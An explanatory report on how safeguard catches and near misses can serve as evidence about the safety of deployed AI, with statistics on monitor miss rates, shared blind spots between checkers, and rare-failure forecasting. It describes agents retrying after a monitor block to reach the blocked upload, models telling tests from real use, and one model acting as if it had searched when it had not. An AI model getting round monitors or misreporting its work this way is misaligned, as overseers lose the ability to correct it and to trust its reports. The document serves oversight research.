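# Near misses and safeguard successes as evidence about the safety of deployed AI

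## What counts as a near miss or a safeguard catch

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies collect reports of near misses because they believe people can learn the same lessons from them as from accidents, without the harm. Companies that run AI systems have near misses too. Sometimes luck prevents the harm. When a safeguard prevents it, the near miss is a *safeguard catch*. For example, a filter might block a dangerous answer, a monitor might halt a program, or an employee might notice something odd and step in.

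A count of catches is hard to interpret. Ten thousand catches in a month might come from excellent safeguards, a system that misbehaves constantly, or a filter that fires at harmless requests. A more basic problem is that the people who keep records of AI incidents disagree on what a near miss is, and one of the most prominent public databases deliberately excludes most safeguard catches.

### One blocked upload

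In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent, a system that works through multi-step tasks by itself, running commands and using websites. An employee asks it for a sales report. While working on the report, the agent tries to upload a file with the names and addresses of 4,000 customers to a public file-sharing site. A monitor, a second program that checks each action before it runs, blocks the upload, so nobody outside the company sees the file. This is both a near miss and a safeguard catch.

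Now change one detail at a time.

- Suppose the agent never tries the upload. It can still read the customer file, and it still has permission to send files to the outside world. That is a hazard: a condition that makes harm possible. Nothing has happened, so no monitor will log anything, and somebody has to go looking for it.
- Suppose there is no monitor, the agent sends the file, and the public site happens to be down. This is a near miss through luck. The customers are exactly as safe as in the original case, but the company has far less reason to relax, since the same action would succeed tomorrow. Quite possibly nobody at the company ever hears about it.
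- Suppose the monitor blocks the upload, but the "customers" are fictional people whom the company made up for testing. This is a false positive, an alert on a case that was not a problem. In the monitor's log it looks just like the real catch until a person opens the file. (The company may still want to know why its agent uploads anything that looks like a customer list.)
- Suppose the monitor lets the upload through and a stranger downloads the file. This is a harm event.

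The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the list suggests. Suppose the file is on the public site for ten minutes before an employee deletes it, and the site's records show no downloads. This is a lucky near miss if harm means that a stranger read the data, but if harm includes breaking a legal duty to protect the data, it has already happened.

Agents often look for another way to finish a job after a block. If the monitor stops an upload at 10:02 and the agent gets the same file onto a different site at 10:05, the log contains a successful block, but the block only delayed the harm by three minutes. So nobody can classify the 10:02 entry properly without knowing what the agent did next.

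### Where the definitions disagree

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) sort events and conditions into four stages by how close they have come to harm. A hazard is a property of a system, such as a dangerous capability, that makes it able to do harm. A situation is a hazard in an environment where the harm could actually occur; they call situations "incidents waiting to happen." The last two stages are near misses and harm events. In the invented case, an agent with careless upload habits is a hazard in a test lab and becomes a situation once the company connects it to real customer files.

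Wei and Heim group hazards and situations as "issues" and near misses and harm events as "incidents" because the two groups are found in different ways. People find issues by testing, such as probing the model before release or auditing its permissions, and find incidents by monitoring the system in use. A developer could be good at one of these and very bad at the other.

The near miss is the difficult part of the scheme. Wei and Heim write that in a near miss, harm generally fails to occur because of circumstances beyond the system's control. Their example is an AI system that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms take down before it spreads. The platforms are plainly outside the system, but the monitor that blocked the customer file is harder to place. If "the system" means the agent alone, the monitor is outside it and the blocked upload is a near miss. But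 if the term covers the whole product, including the monitor, then the system controlled itself and the blocked upload is less clearly a near miss.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that takes submissions from anyone and has editors review them, takes the second view. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed normally does not qualify. A robot's dangerous movement is near harm if a worker nearby cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the movement and shuts itself down. It is also near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning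 scammer. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error, or at most an issue.

This rule is reasonable because a car that brakes normally at a red light has not had a near miss, and an archive that recorded every time a filter worked would quickly fill up with such cases. Still, it can be hard to say where "the system" ends, since Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include human operators and organizational workflows. On that reading, a reviewer whose job is to approve the agent's uploads might be part of the system, while a colleague who happens to glance at the screen is not, even if both stop the same upload.

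Before 2022, the AI Incident Database had no separate category for hazards. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents because the definition was "eventy", meaning that something had to have happened, and introduces the "issue" category for them. Even when an event qualifies as an incident, it can be hard to tell whether harm occurred. An older coding of 100 incidents in the database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

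The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, separates AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect certain basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses. The OECD's "hazard" therefore covers both the agent's unused permission to upload files and the upload that the monitor blocked. Wei and Heim note that they depart from the OECD here by distinguishing conditions, such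 as the permission, from events, such as the attempted upload.

(Laws that oblige developers to report incidents have narrower definitions of their own.)

Put the versions of the invented case side by side and the labels scatter:

| What happens | Four-stage scheme | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent could upload the file but has not tried | Situation | Issue | Hazard |
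| The monitor blocks the upload | Near miss, if the monitor is outside "the system" | Usually not an incident | Hazard |
| The public site happens to be down | Near miss | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The file holds fictional customers | None | None | None |
| A stranger downloads the file | Harm event | Incident | Incident |

The AI Incident Database's rules mostly exclude events like the blocked upload. The OECD's definition of a hazard has room for them, but its public monitor will rarely pick one up, because it relies on news reports and few companies tell the press when their own monitoring works. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. When articles about the same event disagree, the event gets the most common label.

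Shrishak, who works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects to this dependence on the media because near-miss reports would let other developers learn how somebody prevented a serious incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. For now, then, records of safeguard catches are mostly in developers' own logs.

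### What each layer of safeguards catches

Those logs come from several layers of safeguards, and the layers do not all produce the same kind of entry.

The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests before it produces any harmful text. Often nobody can tell whether a refusal is a safeguard catch. If someone asks how to make a poison and the model refuses, that person might be a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and the conversation usually ends there. Refusals are also recorded only as text, so a developer who wants to count them has to search the conversations.

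Classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable, form a layer around the model. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which real-time classifiers screen both what users send and what the model produces. With agents, they can also screen actions. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists mass deletion of files among the things the classifier looks for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or "aimed outside your environment", and the invented upload would belong in that last group. A block at this layer is the clearest kind of catch, because the classifier stopped a specific action that was about to happen, at a specific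 time. But the classifier has to decide quickly, so some of its blocks will be false positives.

Next, slower classifiers that use more compute re-examine the cases that the fast ones flagged. This layer is good at separating real problems from false positives, but it is less good at prevention because the original answer may already have reached the user. It can often stop the next attempt, for instance through an account suspension.

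Developers also periodically run monitors over stored logs. These searches can find failures that the real-time classifiers missed, including patterns that only show across many conversations, but the event is usually over by then. A log review that finds last month's customer upload did not stop it. The review has discovered either a harm event or a near miss in which luck prevented the harm. Log reviews are still the most useful layer for learning about the failures that classifiers miss.

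Human checks can occur at any point in the sequence. With agents, the most common form is an approval prompt, where the agent asks permission and the user clicks yes or no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how constant prompting leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The log is also ambiguous, because it records the same click whether the user said no because the action would have leaked a customer list or just because it wasn't what they wanted.

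Finally, users and bystanders report problems, mostly ones that every other safeguard missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3%. Production incidents are not the same as safety problems, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that automated layers miss a substantial share of problems. Users also tend to report problems to the company they deal with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on consumer products in general, in which 81% of consumers who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI products follow the same pattern, a model's developer may never hear about a failure in an app that another company built on the model.

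### Why one total misleads

Suppose that in one month a developer logs 10,000 refusals, 300 blocked attacks and 12 times when a monitor stopped an agent mid-action. The developer could add these up and announce 10,312 catches, but the total would be nearly meaningless.

The three kinds of entry differ in where the problem came from. A routine refusal starts with a user's request, and most of those users may have meant no harm. A blocked attack starts with someone deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. That person can try repeatedly, so the 300 blocks might come from just four people. When a monitor stops an agent in mid-action, the user may have asked for something innocent, and the dangerous step was the agent's own. Those 12 entries matter more than all the rest to anyone who worries about how AI systems behave when left alone, but if they doubled to 24 the following month, the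 total would rise by only about 0.1 percent.

They also differ in how close they came to harm. If the AI had answered instead of refusing, a would-be poisoner would still have needed ingredients, a victim and the will to act. The upload was blocked at the last step, and the file would otherwise have been public within a second.

Several entries can also come from one event. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that in auto mode the agent tries another approach after a block, and the system goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. One run can therefore produce many blocks. A single attack can also produce three entries if it trips a real-time classifier, goes to slower review and turns up again in a log search. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or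 many as one of the field's open problems.

### Exposure, coverage and detection probability

Even a clean count of one kind of catch needs three other quantities beside it.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a problem, such as conversations or agent runs. An agent with twelve blocked uploads in a thousand runs is very different from one with twelve in ten million. Counts and rates can also follow different trends. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's incident data, shows the number of reported AI incidents rising while the rate per AI-related news event stays stable. News events measure how much journalists write about AI, so the rate per use could still be rising or falling. The unit of exposure also has to stay the same size. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions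 as it did under the previous default. If a developer counted catches per uninterrupted stretch of work, the rate would rise simply because each stretch now contains more actions.

*Coverage* is the share of activity that a safeguard examines. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that turns off permission checks entirely, and The Decoder reports that many developers end up using it. Those sessions add to exposure, but the permission checks will catch nothing in them. A developer who looked only at the number of blocks could mistake a drop in coverage for an improvement in the agent.

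*Detection probability* is the share of real problem cases that a safeguard catches. Anyone who quotes this figure should say whether it includes problems in activity the safeguard never examined, because a monitor may catch nearly every problem in the activity it examines but examine only half of all activity. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, the auto-mode classifier had a higher detection probability for dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the prompts by hand. Evaluators can make that comparison because they know which actions in the test are dangerous and can count the ones that were missed, but nobody has such a list in live use.

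## What a count of catches can and cannot show

Suppose a developer's monitor caught 100 problems last month, and staff have confirmed that all of them were real. The log shows that at least 100 problems occurred and what each looked like, but not how many others the monitor missed. That number could be one, or it could be several hundred, depending on the monitor's detection probability.

### From catches to misses

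Call the true number of problem cases N and the detection probability p. On average, the monitor catches C = Np cases and misses N(1 − p). Nobody knows N, but since N = C/p, the expected number of misses is

C(1 − p)/p.

For 100 catches, this gives:

| Detection probability | Problem cases | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
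| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The log shows the same number of catches in all four rows. A developer who believes p is 0.99 when it is 0.5 underestimates the misses by a factor of about 100.

Low coverage reduces the share of problems caught, just as a weak monitor does. If a monitor examines half of all activity and catches 90% of the problems there, it catches only 45% of all problems, assuming problems are equally common in the other half. For every 100 problems it catches, it misses about 122.

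Trends in catches are ambiguous too. Suppose a monitor catches 100 of 200 problems in March and 50 problems in April. April may have had only 100 problems, with the monitor still catching half of them, so that misses fell from 100 to 50. Or April may have had 200 problems again, with the monitor catching only a quarter of them because a new model failed in ways the monitor's builders didn't expect. In that case, misses rose from 100 to 150. Nor does a rise in catches necessarily mean that the AI is behaving worse, since a developer who installs a better monitor will log more catches even if the AI's behavior hasn't changed.

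Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a confidential system through which American pilots report incidents, and warns that because reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports are not a reliable sign of changes in safety.

So far p has been a single number, but a monitor catches some kinds of problem more easily than others. If it catches 95 of 100 obvious problems and 5 of 100 subtle ones, the subtle ones will be half of all problems and 95 of the 100 misses, but only 5 of the 100 problems in the log. A reader who treats the log as representative will wrongly conclude that subtle problems are rare.

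This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter, which here is the monitor. The bias gets worse if the developer uses the log to evaluate the next monitor. A new monitor with the same strengths and weaknesses would catch about 90% of the logged cases, because most of them are obvious, but only 50% of all the problems that occur.

### Layers with the same blind spot

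Developers use several layers of safeguards partly because a second layer can catch what the first misses. If two layers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, both layers miss only 1% of problems (10% of 10%).

Two layers that each miss 10% of problems will together miss about 1% if their misses are independent, but more if they share a blind spot. For example, if a shared blind spot hides the same 50 of 1,000 problems from both layers, and each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, each still misses 10% overall. About 3 of those further misses will overlap by chance, so together the layers miss about 53 problems, or 5.3%, which is more than five times the figure for independent layers. This is a common-cause failure, in which one weakness makes several safeguards fail together.

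A developer who tests each layer separately won't notice this. The second layer catches 90% of problems when tested alone, but in live use it catches only about 47 of the 100 problems that the first layer let through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two AI checkers. If the checkers have miss rates a and b, the rate at which both miss is

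ab + ρ√(a(1 − a))√(b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product ab is what independence would give, and the rest is the price of failing on the same cases. The result can never exceed the miss rate of the better checker. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, joint misses are 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the better checker's errors are all shared. In the example with 1,000 problems, ρ is about 0.47.

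Two safeguards can fail on the same cases even if different people built them. Software engineers have studied this problem in critical systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and compare the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this improves reliability by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other version is more likely to fail too.

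The effect of difficulty can be large. Suppose 90% of problems are easy and each of two monitors misses 2% of those, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each monitor then misses 10% of problems overall. Even if their misses are independent among the easy problems and among the hard ones, both will miss the same 6.8% of all problems.

*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions of a program is still better than using a single version, though researchers disagree about how much better.

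The concern is greater with AI because developers often use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers the product ab, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be ones that a second model would also make.

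Taking the checker from a different family of models, an obvious remedy, helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge simple true-or-false claims, and read the judgments partly through probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why the benefit is so small, since for two checkers that each miss 10%, the same reduction in correlation lowers joint misses only from about 4.2% to 3.3%. Accuracy helped more in this experiment. Joint errors were 13.3% with the models' written answers and 9.1% with probes, entirely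 because the probes made fewer mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently pick the wrong claim. Judging fixed claims is also much simpler than watching an agent, so the correlations between real monitors could be quite different. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges another's output.

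### How close each event came to an accident

A count of catches gives every catch equal weight, although some events came much closer to causing harm than others. Precursor analysis corrects for this. For an event that completes part of a known path to an accident, the analyst multiplies the event's frequency by the chance that all the remaining barriers would fail. A long-running US program does this for nuclear reactors.

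Suppose a company's agent tries to send customer data outside the company 60 times in a year. A monitor stops 57 attempts, and a network filter stops the other three. If tests suggest that the filter fails one time in five, the expected number of leaks is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 a year. The company had no leaks, but at that failure rate the chance of a year without one is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

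The analyst could also start from the attempts. The monitor fails 5% of the time and the filter 20%, so 60 attempts give 60 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6 leaks, the same answer. It would be wrong to add 0.01 for each of the 57 early catches to 0.2 for each of the three later ones. That gives almost 1.2 leaks because it counts the monitor's failures twice, first as the 5% chance included in each 0.01 and again as the three attempts the monitor actually missed.

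The method is appealing because precursors are much more common than accidents. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, note that precursor data can help produce accurate estimates when accident data is sparse. The literature offers more than one way to combine the numbers, so they compared several estimators in simulations.

The least reliable part of the estimate is usually the probability that the remaining barriers fail. A test of the network filter on ordinary traffic might well give a failure rate of one in five, but the three uploads that reached it had already got past a monitor. If the monitor and the filter share a blind spot, the filter will fail more often on such uploads. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) notes that safety systems' failure probabilities under accident conditions generally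 differ from those under normal conditions. It proposes a mathematical way to represent dependence between failures, but analysts still need evidence of how strong that dependence is. They can also score only events that lie on a path to an accident that someone has already thought of.

Precursor analysis is also limited by misses. In the example, the company knew about all 60 attempts because one of the two barriers recorded each of them. An attempt that both barriers missed would be a leak, and the company might not know about it.

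### Estimating what the monitor missed

To estimate misses from catches, a developer needs evidence from outside the monitor's log. Developers commonly get it in three ways.

#### Planted cases

A developer can add known problem cases to the activity being monitored and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 180 of 200, its catch rate p is about 0.9, and 100 real catches suggest about 11 misses. Allowing for chance variation in a test of that size, the estimate ranges from roughly 7 to 18 misses.

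The larger uncertainty is whether the planted cases resemble the real ones. People can only plant problems they have thought of, and artificial cases may look artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer OpenAI asked a model, GPT-5.2, whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

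That experiment studied whether models recognize tests and did not measure how well they catch problems. But a monitor that runs on a similar model could respond to the same cues and do better on planted cases than on real ones. The agent under test might also behave differently if it recognizes the test.

Williams and colleagues get more realistic material by taking the beginning of a real conversation, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. On three measures of whether a model recognizes a test, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. A developer could plant cases inside real conversations in the same way, but they would not cover problems that nobody has imagined.

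#### Random samples

Reviewers can instead take a random sample of everything the monitor let through and examine each item carefully. This can find problems that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the monitor caught 100 problems in a million conversations, and reviewers read 10,000 of the remaining conversations and find two more. This suggests about 200 misses in total, so p would be only about a third. But an estimate based on two finds is very uncertain, and the 95% range runs from about 24 misses to 720.

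The estimate also assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. If they overlook half of the problems they read, the true number of misses is twice the estimate. A larger sample won't fix this if the reviewers overlook the same kinds of problems as the monitor.

Williams and colleagues made this assumption explicit when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their review would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They found none, so under those assumptions they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of traffic, or about one item in 35,000. Misbehavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very probably at least ten times.

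This is a strong result for a random sample, but in a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a problem just below the threshold could still occur almost 3,000 times a day. The evidence for the assumption about the review is also thin. Williams and colleagues showed that their audit would have found one earlier problem before release, but they call this limited evidence because that problem was fairly common.

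#### Capture–recapture

The third method, which comes from ecology, compares two channels that find problems separately. As *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains, researchers catch some animals, tag and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have tags. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients, using a name or number in place of the tag.

If the first channel finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

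N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose a monitor finds 1,000 problem cases in a month. Staff who haven't seen the monitor's results report 20 cases, 16 of which the monitor also found. The monitor therefore caught 80% of the cases staff reported, so its 1,000 cases should be about 80% of the total, which gives an estimated total of 1,250. Together, the monitor and staff found 1,004 different cases, leaving about 246 that both missed.

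The estimate depends heavily on those 20 reports. If the overlap were 14 instead of 16, the total would be 1,429. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers and has a confidence interval. For this example, that version gives a total of about 1,236, with a confidence interval of 988 to 1,483, the low end of which is below the number of cases already found.

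More seriously, the method assumes that the two channels are independent and that every case is equally easy to find, but both channels tend to notice the same obvious cases. Suppose the month really had 3,000 problems, 1,000 obvious and 2,000 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, while staff notice 16 obvious ones and 4 subtle ones. As before, the monitor lists 1,000 problems and staff list 20, with 16 on both lists, so the estimate is still 1,250 instead of 3,000. If staff had noticed subtle problems as readily as obvious ones, they would have reported 32 subtle ones instead of 4, and the formula would have given the correct total of 1,000 × 48/16 = 3,000.

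Public health researchers often run into this problem. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, used an estimator designed to give a lower bound for the total number of cases, because patients with milder cases were expected to be less likely to be tested, to test positive and to be reported to the authorities.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if staff seldom report problems that the monitor has already flagged, because the overlap shrinks. In the original example, they might report all 4 of the unflagged problems they noticed but only 4 of the 16 flagged ones. The formula would then give 1,000 × 8/4 = 2,000 instead of 1,250.

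Two lists alone cannot show which of these is happening. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, repeats a warning that neither assumption can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third lets researchers assess the dependence between the other two, but it found only one study that used three. When two sources clearly depend on each other, researchers can merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did this with two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records.

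For an AI developer, a fast classifier and a slower one that re-examines only what the fast one flagged should count as one source. User complaints would make a better second source, although users also notice obvious problems most easily. No version of the formula will count a kind of problem that no source can detect.

### What a record of no failures shows

Many safety records contain no failures. The formula for misses is useless for these records because it gives zero misses when there are zero catches, whatever p is.

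A record of zero failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability q of failure, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate much above 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

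AI evaluations often report zeros as well. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no instances of a particular misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about one in 930. In the paper's main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords, and fails if the code could leak information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, both for the original model and for a version with extra safety training. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

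The rule of three limits the underlying failure rate, but it is easy to misuse as a limit on the number of failures in the next batch. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show that, after 1,000 clean runs, we should have less than 95% confidence that the next 1,000 will contain at most three failures. They suggest a "Rule of Four" for such predictions.

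The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand runs of the same easy task are weak evidence about a different task. And the failures have to be noticed. If a monitor catches each failure with probability p, a log of n runs with no recorded failures puts an upper bound of 3/(np) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. For 30,000 runs, the bound is one in 10,000 with a perfect monitor and one in 1,000 with a monitor that catches a tenth of failures.

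Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a clean record can go for software that must almost never fail. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. That may sound excessive, but it amounts to a chance of about 10% that at least one such failure will occur in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They assume that failures arrive at a constant rate about which the observer knows nothing beforehand. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is then

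t/(t + s).

So a system that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of lasting as long again, and a 10% chance of lasting nine times as long again. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years for a single copy, before expecting an even chance of another billion.

People can reasonably start with more knowledge than this, for instance from similar products. But if the test is short, their conclusion will come almost entirely from what they believed at the start. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. That person essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

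Unlike an aircraft, a popular AI service accumulates exposure very quickly. It can handle a hundred million conversations in a day. If those conversations were independent, all had the same failure rate and contained no failures, including undetected ones, they would lower the upper bound on that rate to three in 100 million. The main difficulty is meeting those conditions. The service also keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterward. A developer who replaces its model every few months faces the same problem on a larger scale, since the old model's clean record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

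### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

Since plain counting needs so many trials, researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. Two requests that have produced only refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, so a test can reveal which one came closer to failure.

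The method has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability r of every request in a test set. For one specific answer, this takes a single pass through the model, which computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. For a broader kind of behavior, researchers have to sample many answers.
2. Convert each r into a score, −log(−log r), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
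3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about −2.7 for the riskiest in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last request would produce the bad answer about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the test of 1,000 had a probability above about 0.01%.

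Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests. In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but too rough to certify that a model is safe. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the test requests from the same source as the later ones.

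A later test shows why the source matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that the method can fail if the scores stop following a straight line far beyond the test set, or if the test set lacks the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. In their hypothetical example, one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind. A test set of a million would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. The line would describe only the ordinary prompts, so nothing in the test would suggest that the forecast was wrong.

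A better forecasting method cannot help if scores on common requests carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

Other researchers deliberately make failures more common, then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

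Testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Mild rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the next user's version. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm produces one harmful answer a day on average.

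Reichherzer and colleagues' method lets developers estimate how often a model still produces a failure it was trained to avoid. Developers mathematically reverse the effect of the training and continue in the same direction until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to calculate the trained model's rate. Of the researchers' 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. With about 1,000 labeled runs, they could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. The method requires access to the model both before and after the training, which the developer has but outside researchers often don't.

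These results are promising, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy." Most of the methods estimate how often a model does something that researchers have already defined and can recognize. The simulations of Williams and colleagues can also reveal new kinds of failure, because auditors read the simulated replies without a fixed list of problems to look for. But a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Even for known problems, the forecasts can be far off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of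 the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

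## Whether near misses predict accidents in other industries

Near misses sometimes predict accidents in the records that factories, mines and power plants have kept for decades, but much less reliably than many safety managers have believed. AI developers rarely know the detection probability they need to estimate how many failures their safeguards miss from how many they catch. If near misses and harm events rose and fell together, developers could instead watch the common near misses to learn about the rare harm events.

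### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Some base entire safety systems on it, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals.

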